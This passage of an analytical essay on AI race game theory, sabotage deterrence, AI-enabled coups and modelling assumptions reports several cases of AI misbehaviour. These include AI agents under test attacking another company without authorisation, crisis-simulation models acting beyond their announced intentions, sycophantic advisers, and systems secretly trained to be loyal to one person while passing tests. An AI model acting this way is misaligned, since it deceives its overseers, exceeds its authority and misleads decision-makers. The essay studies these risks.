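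A settlement of x units is worth 0.44x to the ruling party, and a war is worth 29.6. The party therefore won't accept a settlement of less than 67 units, but State 2 won't offer more than 60. War follows because it helps the party keep power, although it leaves the country worse off.

### When two agencies disagree about the danger

A state considering an attack on a rival's AI project may also be unsure whether the project will succeed. Suppose attacking now is worth 0.3 to the state, after allowing for retaliation. Waiting is worth 0.5 if the rival doesn't gain dominance and 0 if it does. If the rival's chance of gaining dominance is q, waiting is worth 0.5(1 − q), so attacking is the better choice when q is above 40%.

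Now suppose the state's intelligence service puts q at 30% and its defence ministry puts it at 50%. Waiting is worth 0.35 by the service's estimate, so the state should wait, but only 0.25 by the ministry's, so it should attack. Unlike the three bodies in the earlier voting cycle, the two agencies want the same things and disagree only about q. If the head of government averages their estimates, waiting and attacking are worth the same.

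An analyst who models this state as a single optimising actor can't predict what it will do without knowing whose estimate it will use. Mistakes make the prediction even less reliable. A government that accepted the lower estimate but chose by the logit rule with a precision of 5 would still attack about 44% of the time.

The agencies' disagreement matters only because the threshold lies between their estimates. If likely retaliation reduced the value of an attack to 0.2, the threshold would be 60% and both agencies would advise waiting. If a covert cyberattack were worth 0.4, the threshold would be 20% and both would advise attacking. In either case, the analyst could treat the state as one actor.

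### When would a moratorium serve both states?

The usual objection to a moratorium is that each state would gain by breaking it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* tests this with a game in which two states each choose once between racing and pausing. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, but the formulas in its appendix make the results easy to check.

One state may start ahead. The capability gap, Δ, combines advantages such as computing power, research progress and economic size. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

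1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where σ is technological uncertainty. When σ is small, even a slight lead almost guarantees victory, and when it is large, the race is closer to a coin toss.

A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the winner takes everything, so the loser gets 0. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C. With W = 1, a C of 2 puts catastrophe twice as far below defeat as victory is above it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, C is effectively 0, so the teams can never consider a disaster worse than total defeat.

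Real people have held very different views about C. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies that C is negative. Katzke and Futerman cite the physicist Arthur Compton, whose view implies a very large C. He thought it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test.

Pausing is completely safe in the model, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. But a state that races alone multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). With σ = 0.1, two equal states each have a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice, but if only one races, it has an 82% chance.

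With W = 1 and C = 4, the formulas give one of these equal states the following payoffs.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| State races | 0.20 | −0.18 |

This is a coordination game like the one in the first section, so both pausing and both racing are stable.

### The four worlds

The preprint divides cases into four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable. The table gives the range of C for each world, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, for two equal states and for a leader that has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

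| World | Stable outcome | Equal states | Clear leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both race, or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | None |
| Subversion | Leader pauses and laggard races | None | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Subversion occurs because the two states have different things to lose. The leader still has a 62% chance of winning if it pauses while the laggard races, so it prefers not to add to the risk. The laggard would probably lose a safe contest, so it races despite the risk.

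A clear lead can also make a moratorium easier. If C is 5, equal states need to trust each other to pause. A clear leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the laggard then does best by pausing too. Efforts to keep power balanced between two states could therefore make restraint harder to reach, although they reduce the concentration of power. With these values of W and σ, the Trust world disappears once the leader's chance of winning exceeds about 79%.

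### How much depends on the 15%?

The preprint bases its 15% on surveys of AI researchers. It cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction. An earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%, while typical median forecasts for extinction alone are around 5%. The model depends on the difference in risk between a race and a pause, which none of these figures measures.

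The next table gives the two thresholds for equal states. Only racing is stable below the lower threshold, while pausing is best above the upper one whatever the rival does.

| Case | Lower threshold for C | Upper threshold for C |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage falls to 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Uncertainty rises to 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Risk from racing is 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
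| Risk from racing is 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

Pausing is more attractive when the winner's prize is smaller, and when uncertainty is greater, because racing then gives a smaller advantage. If racing is more dangerous, mutual restraint becomes stable at a lower C, but a state needs a much higher C before it will pause alone. The model assumes that moving faster means taking more risk, so a more reckless rival is also faster.

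In the preprint's formulas, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck affects the contest, though the preprint describes it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Because one state wins even when both pause, the model's moratorium is closer to a slow, safe race than to a ban.

The result can still hold for a real ban, but it then depends on how much a state values a world without superintelligence. Suppose nobody builds superintelligence while both states pause, and a state that breaks the ban wins unless there is a catastrophe. Breaking the ban is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C. A state that values the world without superintelligence at 0.5 keeps the ban if C is above 2.3. One that values it at 0.3 keeps the ban if C is above 3.7.

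### Limits of the moratorium model

Roussel and colleagues expect some of their simplifications to make a moratorium look too easy and others to make it look too hard. Having more than two players would probably make restraint less likely. Greater uncertainty about who was ahead would probably make restraint more likely, as in the basic race model. In some cases, a state might do best with a third option, which is to continue development but spend more on safety.

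In a contest with more than one move, a state might pause until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead of its rival. The model ends when one state builds superintelligence, although the loser might then build its own and add to the danger. It also leaves out competition for power within each state.

The model also treats C as a fact that both states know, but governments act on their own estimates, which may differ. The preprint cites open letters, opinion polls and government action as evidence that these estimates are rising. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks later that year.

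This is good evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show whether any government considers a catastrophe two or ten times as bad as defeat. Policy has also been uneven. The preprint lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety as a sign of progress, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Can threats of sabotage keep the peace?

Deterrence by sabotage does not require governments to trust each other, but it can be hard for them to see what rivals are developing, set clear red lines and keep sabotage from escalating. *Superintelligence Strategy* discusses all three problems and proposes safeguards.

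A state can sabotage a dangerous project only if it finds the project in time. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be nearly impossible to hide, because rivals could watch its construction sites, energy use, supply chains and researchers. But the size of a data centre doesn't reveal what it is training. Fearon also points out that states have reasons to conceal their capabilities, especially if revealing them would make an attack easier.

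*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends espionage and inspections, and says the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. But inspectors might learn military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to build trust often reveal so much that they endanger a state's security.

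*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI systems could inspect code on site and report only whether a project followed the rules, though it calls the idea speculative. Katzke and Futerman expect inspection to be less difficult, because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and the economy wouldn't yet depend on it. They concede that inspections would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

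Visibility could also cause the attack that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Amadori and colleagues expect laggards to strike if they can see, or reliably predict, that they are about to lose. Inspections are therefore more useful if they begin early, while the states can still agree to slow the project.

Red lines are harder to set for AI than for a missile launch, because a project can become more dangerous gradually. *Superintelligence Strategy* advises states to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary services, and to make their readiness to sabotage common knowledge. Fearon's bargaining model casts doubt on whether an announcement could create that common knowledge. If announcing a red line carries no penalty or risk, a state does best to claim whatever would win it the largest concession, so its rival learns nothing. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany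 that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia, but German leaders already expected Russia to bluster.

Actions that involve a sacrifice or a risk are more convincing. A state can mobilise troops, or its leader can make a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking. Fearon notes that such a promise doesn't fit a purely unitary state, because it works only if the leader answers to somebody at home. Demonstrating cyberweapons would also involve a sacrifice, but it might help the rival defend against them.

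To limit escalation, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states agree on a ladder of responses, from espionage up to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. It also proposes that states build large data centres far from cities and improve their cyberweapons so that they don't need missiles. These measures don't resolve Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's worry that only missiles would work against a well-protected project. For this problem, the paper proposes an understanding not to fortify data centres, similar to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences.

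Another difficulty is that the paper prefers quiet sabotage, which can pass for an ordinary failure because training runs often go wrong by themselves. Such an attack may delay a project without provoking retaliation. But if the target blames a software fault, it learns nothing about its rival's resolve and is not deterred from starting again.

Deterrence also has to last until states reach a better arrangement. Powell describes a second path to war, in which a state attacks because permanent deterrence costs more than trying to remove the threat. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force the United States to consider starting a war. The AI standoff in *Superintelligence Strategy* isn't meant to last for decades, and the paper predicts that states that want the benefits of better AI will accept more inspections.

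### Which assumptions does each argument need?

Each of the four conclusions depends on some of its assumptions more than on others.

| Conclusion | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Threats of sabotage deter a bid for dominance | Whoever controls the project foresees sabotage that would work | Unity in the state making the threat |
| Rational states should not race | Both governments recognise the danger | The threat to democracy at home |
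| A race ends in dominance, loss of control or war | A lead that keeps growing, and no agreement | Precise calculation by either state |
| A moratorium can serve each state | A high enough C, and governments that can stop their own firms | Equal capabilities |

Deterrence can work even if the threatening state's agencies disagree, because a government planning a bid for dominance has to consider the chance that the more aggressive agency will get its way. The assumption that the deterred government is rational is harder to drop. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that its scheme requires keeping dangerous AI capabilities in the hands of rational actors. The people making decisions about the AI project don't need to calculate precisely, but they have to understand that they will probably lose the project.

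Katzke and Futerman's case against racing also depends on what governments believe. They describe an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If an agreement reduced the 20% to 5%, the same government would hold back. But a government that saw no risk in its own project would keep building even with the agreement.

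The warning about power at home doesn't fit well with a model that treats a state as a single actor seeking only to survive, because such a state could survive a coup by the people who controlled its AI. The warning matters to citizens and legislators, but the people who expect to control the AI might see the same prospect as a reason to race. The other two dangers, war and loss of control, are enough to support the argument against racing.

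The forecast by Amadori and colleagues requires much less of decision-makers. A government could race, or a laggard could attack, because it had calculated the odds or because it had misjudged them. The forecast depends instead on the lead growing. A laggard that caught up through diffusion would have less reason to attack, and the leader might never dominate. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes are harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate AI research.

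The case for a moratorium still holds when states differ in capability, but it requires governments to be able to control their own firms. If the states are equal and C is 4, each government would keep to a mutual pause. But a firm that ignored most of the harm to other people, as in the first section's example, might set C at 1 and race against a paused rival. The moratorium could then fail even though both governments wanted it.

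## Could AI make states and firms more unified and more rational?

Most of the divisions described so far exist because states and firms consist of people, who can argue, delay, resign or refuse. If AI systems did these people's work and followed orders, a state or firm might behave much more like the single player in a race model. If the systems also gave good advice, its choices might come closer to the best available. The assumptions that states and firms are unified and rational could therefore be false today but become more accurate as AI spreads.

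Large projects have always needed large workforces. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. A leader who could use AI workers instead would have to convince fewer people that a project was at least acceptable.

### Why a coup needs many people

Seizing a government has also needed cooperation. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a military coup is a coordination game, in which officers try to join whichever side they expect most other officers to join. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) explains that Singh rejects two older views of a coup, as a battle that the stronger side wins and as a violent election that the more popular side wins.

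Suppose an officer values ending up on the winning side at 10 and on the losing side at 0, and gets an extra 2 for supporting the side they prefer. If the coup succeeds with probability p, an officer who prefers the government gets 10p by joining the coup and 10(1 − p) + 2 by staying loyal, so they join if p is above 60%. An officer who prefers the rebels joins if p is above 40%. A broadcast that raised everyone's estimate of p from 30% to 70% would win over the whole army without changing anyone's opinion of the government. This is why rebels try to capture radio stations, and why Singh advises them to announce that they have already won instead of explaining their cause.

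Singh's evidence includes a database of coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, hundreds of hours of interviews about seven attempts in Ghana. He also studied the failed Soviet coup of 1991. The plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side spread the message that soldiers were deserting the plotters, who became almost certain that their troops would disobey and cancelled an attack on the parliament.

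Orbach thinks Singh relies too heavily on Ghana and is wrong to dismiss ideology. In February 1936, junior Japanese officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers began to think they would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the coup down. Because officers considered him divine, nobody important could keep supporting the rebels. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz cites a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana in which the plotters controlled the message but loyal mid-ranking officers still arrested them.

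On either account, a coup can fail because of what soldiers believe. Automated forces that obeyed whoever gave the orders would remove this obstacle. The Soviet plotters would not have had to wonder whether their troops would attack, and drones would not have deferred to the emperor unless someone had trained them to.

Even partial automation would help coup plotters. Suppose a coup needs half of an army's 100 equal units. If 40 are automated and obey the plotters, they need only 10 of the other 60, or one in six. The remaining officers would know this, so they would think the coup more likely to succeed and be more willing to join.

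### The price of loyalty

Rulers also need supporters after taking power. Selectorate theory, set out in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002), distinguishes two groups. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, such as the voters in a democracy or the party members in a one-party state. The winning coalition is the smallest group whose support keeps the leader in power.

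In their example, a leader has $1,000 to spend. Spending it all on a public good, such as the rule of law, would be worth $20 to every citizen. A leader who needs 10 supporters can instead give them $100 each, which they prefer. A leader who needs 100 can give them only $10 each, so they prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to each supporter. If AI reduced the number of supporters a leader needs from 100 to 10, the leader would have a reason to stop providing public goods, even if the leader's own aims had not changed.

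The number of possible replacements matters too. *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of lecture slides, presents a simpler version in which a challenger offers to spend the whole budget on a new coalition but can't promise anyone a place in it. The budget is R, the coalition has W members and the selectorate has S members. A supporter who defects has a W/S chance of receiving R/W, so defecting is worth R/S on average. When private payments are the only goods on offer, the leader has to match this amount for each of the W supporters, at a total cost of WR/S.

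| Supporters needed | Selectorate | What a defector can expect | Leader's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% chance of $10, worth $1 | $100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% chance of $100, worth $1 | $10 |
| 10 | 100 | 10% chance of $100, worth $10 | $100 |

Loyalty gets cheaper only when the number of people a leader needs falls faster than the number who could replace them. In the last row, AI has reduced the coalition and the selectorate equally, so the leader saves nothing.

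The theory also assumes that all supporters are equally important. If a handful of technicians could switch off a ruler's automated army, each could demand far more than an ordinary general. A ruler would avoid this problem only if AI could also maintain, supply and guard itself.

### AI staff loyal to one person

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe how a small group might do without most human supporters. A head of state could have military and government AI systems trained to obey them personally instead of the law. A company's leaders could make a system secretly loyal to them, even though it behaved normally in tests. If that system helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to versions that armies and ministries later used. Finally, a few people could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons,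 leaving anyone who might stop them with weaker ones.

80,000 Hours adds that a group with a large advantage in hacking could take over or disable other people's military systems. It acknowledges these scenarios may sound far-fetched and hopes armies will be cautious, but worries that rivalry between states could make armies rush. The group might not need a large force, since a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

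A single-actor model leaves out these routes because they happen inside the actor, and the omission can also cause errors about relations between countries. In the first section's two-country game with a shared cost of 3, a country that accelerates alone gains only 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2 from its better chance of winning. This is less than the cost, so both countries can settle on restraint. Suppose the official who runs one country's AI programme expects to take over the government if that country wins, and so values winning at 20 instead of 10. Accelerating alone is then worth 0.25 × (20 − 2) = 4.5 to the official, which is more than the cost, so the official accelerates. An analyst could put the larger prize into a single-actor model, but would have to look inside the country to know about it.

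Whoever staged such a coup might not stay in control. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that a person who relies on AI to seize power has to trust it, and can't easily use people to keep it in check. An AI system with its own aims could then take power for itself. Human supporters can cause trouble for a ruler, but they also protect the ruler against such a system.

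Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems. These measures would deliberately keep the state divided. An AI clerk that refused an illegal order would obstruct a president as much as a human clerk who did the same. How closely AI makes states fit the single-actor model therefore depends partly on what governments and companies decide to build.

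### Would AI advice lead to better choices?

Good AI advisers could bring decision-makers closer to rational optimisation in some respects. They could give a government more accurate beliefs about a rival's progress and examine a thousand plans where a ministry would have examined two. They would do less to resolve inconsistent aims. The security agency, economics ministry and legislature in the earlier voting example would still produce a cycle even if each had a perfect adviser, because their aims differ.

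Better advisers can also give worse advice as a group. Suppose a leader follows the majority of five human advisers, who are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right 84% of the time. If the leader replaces them with five copies of an AI model that is right 80% of the time, and all the copies make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

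Errors could be more dangerous when rivals share them. Suppose each of two rival governments has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the other is about to attack. If their errors are independent, both are wrong at once 1% of the time. If they consult the same model and its errors mislead both in the same way, both are wrong 10% of the time. Both are also right more often, 90% of the time instead of 81%. But when only one government is frightened, the other's restraint may calm it. When both are frightened, each would see the other making the preparations it feared.

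Another problem is that an AI adviser trained to please its user may recommend whatever the user already favours. Suppose a leader thinks a plan has an even chance of working, and an honest adviser who is right 80% of the time endorses it. The leader should then be 80% confident. An adviser who endorses every plan the leader likes provides no information, so the leader should stay at 50%. A leader who can't tell the two advisers apart will become too confident, and with AI staff there may be no rival official to object.

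### Language models in simulated crises

Several recent experiments have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. Each model played one crisis against a copy of itself. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models were given descriptions of the options but not the scores Payne assigned to them, which went up to 1,000.

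| Model | Average forecast error | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The win counts exclude the three games in which a model played a copy of itself. The models often predicted their opponents well, but some of their worst errors came just before a deadline. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit, where the median of its highest points on the scale was 175. In games with a deadline, that median was 900. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations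 for a real strike, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back.

GPT-5.2's change of behaviour could be rational. A player who is certain to lose when time runs out risks little by gambling, like the weak teams in the basic race model. The opponents' mistakes are harder to reconcile with a Nash equilibrium, because the opponents mispredicted GPT-5.2's behaviour when it mattered most.

No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Refusing to concede isn't always a mistake, but a player that never concedes probably isn't weighing each option.

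Claude didn't reliably correct problems it had noticed. On one turn, it wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, then escalated to the level of a strategic nuclear threat. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low stakes, but once a crisis turned nuclear, most of its actions went further than it had announced. If governments used advisers like this, rivals would have even less reason to believe a declared red line.

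All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of those games and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

Other studies found that models tended to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models chose from 27 options over a simulated 14-day crisis. All of them escalated at first, none de-escalated during the game, and the researchers found no predictable pattern. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China over the Taiwan Strait. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to how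 the scenario was described.

These experiments don't show what would happen if models advised human leaders, who could reject the advice. Payne's deadlines were also part of the scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effects of time pressure and the story. Models respond strongly to instructions, as they did in the race games, so a defence ministry could probably make its AI advisers more cautious. Still, the results give us reason not to assume that an AI adviser will move a government towards optimal play just because it reasons fluently and forecasts well.

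Speed could cancel out an improvement in judgement. Suppose human staff review a crisis once a day, and each review has a 1% chance of a misreading that causes escalation. Over 14 days, the chance of at least one such misreading is 13%. If AI staff review the crisis every hour and are a tenth as likely to misread it each time, they make 336 reviews over the same period, and the chance rises to 29%. Fast systems might also correct mistakes sooner, but that would help only if the rival waited long enough to receive the correction.

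### Software that acts without permission

The arguments for greater unity all depend on AI staff doing what their owners want. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test attacked another company, Hugging Face, without OpenAI's authorisation. The agents also didn't all behave alike. METR reports that about 700 of some 1,200 took part, and the rest may have declined to join in or been busy with something else.

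This was a test, and AI staff doing routine office work might be more reliable. But it shows that replacing people with software can divide a firm in a new way. Human employees who disagree with their managers can resign or talk to reporters, while AI agents have no career to lose, and hundreds of them can act together before a manager notices.

In the basic race model, a team that chooses a safety level of 0.75 gets exactly that, with a 25% risk of disaster. If its AI researchers skipped some precautions and the true level was 0.6, the risk would be 40%. The team would have optimised correctly but would still face a risk it did not choose. Its rivals would see only its speed, and might conclude that it had decided to skip precautions.

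A similar incident between countries could be much more serious. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory during a test, the Chinese government would have to decide whether the United States had ordered an attack. In Payne's simulation, too, only the player whose action went wrong knows that it was an accident. A government that modeled its rival as a single actor would tend to assume that every action was deliberate.

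### Institutions that drift away from everyone's aims

AI could also weaken human control without a coup or an AI that disobeys. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, buy, vote and fight. Competition gives firms and governments a reason to replace people with cheaper or better AI. Institutions that depend less on people have less reason to serve them. These changes can reinforce one another, for example if companies that profit from automation use the money to lobby for rules that allow more of it.

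Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on workers, and a health programme would increase the revenue from those taxes by a tenth. Total revenue would rise by 6%, so the programme would pay for itself if it cost 3% of revenue. Once AI companies provide most of the revenue and workers only 10%, the same programme would raise total revenue by 1% and still cost 3%. A government that cared only about its budget would cancel it, even though nobody had decided to take anything away from workers.

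Selectorate theory suggests the objection that leaders in a democracy need a majority of voters, whoever pays the taxes. If a politician must win 20 million votes, public goods remain the cheapest way to get them. Oil revenue lets some governments manage without taxing their citizens much, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. 80,000 Hours replies that elections might lose much of their influence if events moved too fast for them, and that misinformation and lobbying could distort the vote. But it adds that strong competition could give ordinary people access to very capable AI, and that AI could make it easier to find out what citizens want.

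Leaders could lose control too. A chief executive who overruled her company's AI systems might lose customers to a firm that followed its own systems' advice. She would then have to approve whatever her systems recommended or let the company shrink. The company's choices might become very consistent, so that it met List and Pettit's conditions for a group agent better than it does today. But its aims might not match those of its executives, staff or shareholders. An analyst who correctly treated it as a single optimising actor could still predict its behaviour badly by assuming that it shared its chief executive's stated aims.

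Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism but don't measure how fast it works, so their argument doesn't show whether the drift would take five years or fifty. The drift would also be hard to detect with the usual measures of concentration. In a coup, a few identifiable people gain what others lose, but if institutions drift away from everyone's aims, each person's share of wealth and votes could stay the same while everyone loses influence over what happens.

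## Which way do the simplifications push the results, and how can an analyst check?

A model that ignores disagreement inside a country will probably predict that the country pulls ahead of its rivals sooner than it would. The same model will fail to predict a coup in that country. Whether simple models exaggerate the concentration of power therefore depends on whether an analyst wants to predict concentration between countries or within one.

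### Likely errors for each outcome

In the table, "too fast" means that a model predicts concentration sooner than we would expect, and "too slow" means later. The row on static capabilities covers models that assume today's leads and technology will stay the same. Nobody has measured these errors, so the entries are judgements about which mechanism is likely to be strongest.

| Simplification | One state dominates others | One firm dominates a market | A small group seizes power |
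|---|---|---|---|
| Unitary actor | Too fast, because agencies, firms and voters can slow deployment and oppose export limits. Reverses if competition between a country's own firms speeds up its research. | Too fast, because staff can leave and take their knowledge with them. Reverses if firms that look like rivals depend on the same owner or supplier. | Too slow, because the model contains nobody who could seize power from within. Reverses if the model includes plotters but treats them as one person, since real plotters may not trust each other. |
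| Static capabilities | Too slow, because a lead can pay for hardware and speed up AI research. Reverses if rivals copy faster than the lead grows. | Too fast, because rivals have often matched new models within months. Reverses if the largest firm can spread its training costs over many more customers. | Too slow, because plotters need fewer people as AI takes over military and official work. Reverses if governments make sure those AI systems refuse illegal orders. |
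| Rational optimisation | Too slow, because one country may race alone by mistake and gain a lead. Reverses if the leading country's investors are short-sighted and spend too little. | Too fast, because real investors may ignore distant profits and fund less growth. Reverses if they overestimate one firm and give it far more money than its rivals. | Too slow, because overconfident plotters may attempt a coup that careful ones would avoid. Reverses if potential plotters overestimate the resistance they would meet. |

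We can be most confident about how the unitary assumption affects results about seizures of power, because the effect follows from the model's structure, and least confident about how static capabilities affect results about dominance between states. Leads in model quality have lasted months, which suggests that followers can catch up, but leads in hardware take years to close. The direction of the error also depends on what the model holds fixed. A model that fixes the size of the lead leaves out feedback, so it is probably too slow. Sytsma lets feedback widen the lead at constant rates, which may be too fast, because catching up may get easier when there is more to copy.

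All three simplifications make market dominance look closer than it probably is. But market models may sometimes make it look too distant, because several of the conditions that reverse this effect could hold at once. For example, if three AI developers rented computing power from one company, and that company also had the most customers for its own AI model, it might dominate the market sooner than a simple market model would predict.

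An assumption can also change the predicted danger without changing how concentrated power becomes. In the basic race model, replacing two states with six hostile firms triples the risk of disaster, but one actor wins in either case.

### How one error changes the size of another

We can't add up the errors in the table, because the size of one often depends on another. Sytsma's leader-follower equations give an example. Suppose hardware is plentiful, and the technology gap Δx and the deployment gap Δz each decay by 0.2 a year. Suppose also that β, the rate at which deployment improves technology, and ρ, the rate at which better technology becomes wider deployment, are both 0.3.

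In the long run both gaps grow at the same rate, g. The equations then become (g + 0.2)Δx = βΔz and (g + 0.2)Δz = ρΔx. Multiplying them together gives

g = √(βρ) − 0.2.

With both parameters at 0.3, g is 0.1, so the lead doubles in about 7 years.

This calculation treats each country as a single economy that adopts AI whenever it becomes useful. If regulators, unions and cautious managers halve ρ to 0.15, the lead grows by only 1.2% a year and takes about 57 years to double. The lead stops growing when ρ is about 0.13, and if they cut ρ to 0.1, the lead halves in about 26 years.

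The same resistance matters much less when feedback is strong.

| β and ρ without resistance | Lead without resistance | Lead after resistance halves ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | Doubles in 69 years | Halves in 13 years |
| 0.3 | Doubles in 7 years | Doubles in 57 years |
| 0.9 | Doubles in 1 year | Doubles in 1.6 years |

Ignoring internal politics is therefore a small error if AI improves very quickly through use, but it reverses the forecast if that feedback is weak. An analyst can't judge how safe the unitary assumption is without also making an assumption about capabilities.

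Two errors can also cancel. Suppose an analyst ignores the resistance that halves ρ to 0.15, but also fails to notice that β has doubled to 0.6 because new AI systems learn more from each use. The true doubling time is again 7 years, so the analyst's forecast would be correct even though both assumptions behind it were wrong. The forecast would fail as soon as either the resistance or β changed. For example, if a new government removed the resistance, the lead would double in about 3 years.

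### When the follower resists too

Some kinds of resistance don't matter if both countries have the same amount, but other kinds still do.

Suppose better technology raises deployment by 33% a year in the leading country and by 30% a year in the follower, so the leader gains 3 percentage points a year. If a shortage of electricians lowers both rates by 5 points, to 28% and 25%, the leader still gains 3 points. But if licensing rules block half of all new uses in both countries, the rates fall to 16.5% and 15%, and the leader gains only 1.5 points.

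The licensing rules correspond to halving ρ in Sytsma's equations, since ρ multiplies the technology gap. The 57-year doubling time therefore applies to two countries with equal resistance. If only the leader had such rules, it would fall behind in deployment by 13.5 points a year in this example.

The follower's resistance can also help the leader. The deployment gap normally decays because the follower adopts the leader's existing uses of AI. If resistance slows this as well, and the gap's decay rate falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the lead doubles in about 10 years even with ρ at 0.15. To predict the effect of resistance, an analyst needs to know whether it blocks new uses, the copying of existing ones, or both.

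### Can we judge a model by its predictions?

Economists have long disagreed about how much false assumptions matter. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a theory by how well it predicts what it is meant to predict, not by how realistic its assumptions are. He gave the example of an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict well by assuming that he calculates the best angles with complicated formulas, even though he doesn't.

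To apply Friedman's rule, modellers have to say what their model is for. The 2023 crisis at OpenAI, for example, counts against a single-actor model of who controls the company, but not against one that predicts only how fast the company releases new systems.

But the rule works best when there are many outcomes to check, such as a billiard player's thousands of shots, and a race to AGI may happen only once. Testing a model on its early predictions instead may not help much, because models with different predictions for the distant future often make similar ones for the next few years. Suppose a leading country starts out 22% richer than its follower, with both gaps at 0.1. Under the equations above, the leader's income then develops as follows.

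| | Leader's income advantage after 2 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No resistance (ρ = 0.3) | 28% | 338% |
| Resistance (ρ = 0.15) | 23% | 30% |

After two years, the forecasts differ by five percentage points, and a recession or a change in oil prices could easily account for that. By the time the difference is obvious, it may be too late for the follower to respond.

A model that has predicted well can also fail when conditions change. If somebody tilted the billiard table, the formulas would predict that the player adjusts perfectly, but a player who relied on habit would miss for a while. To predict his shots then, we would need to know how he chooses them. Advanced AI could change the conditions under which firms and governments make decisions, so a model's past success is weaker evidence here than it would be in a stable market.

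### Comparing models with different simplifications

Biologists have faced a similar problem. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, imagined a model that faithfully copied the complexity of living populations. It might need 100 equations and hundreds of measurements, many of which would each take a lifetime. Even if somebody solved the equations, the answer would be too complicated to mean anything to us.

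Levins thought that modellers could not maximise generality, realism and precision at once. He therefore recommended studying a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If the models lead to similar results, those results probably don't depend on the details of any one model.

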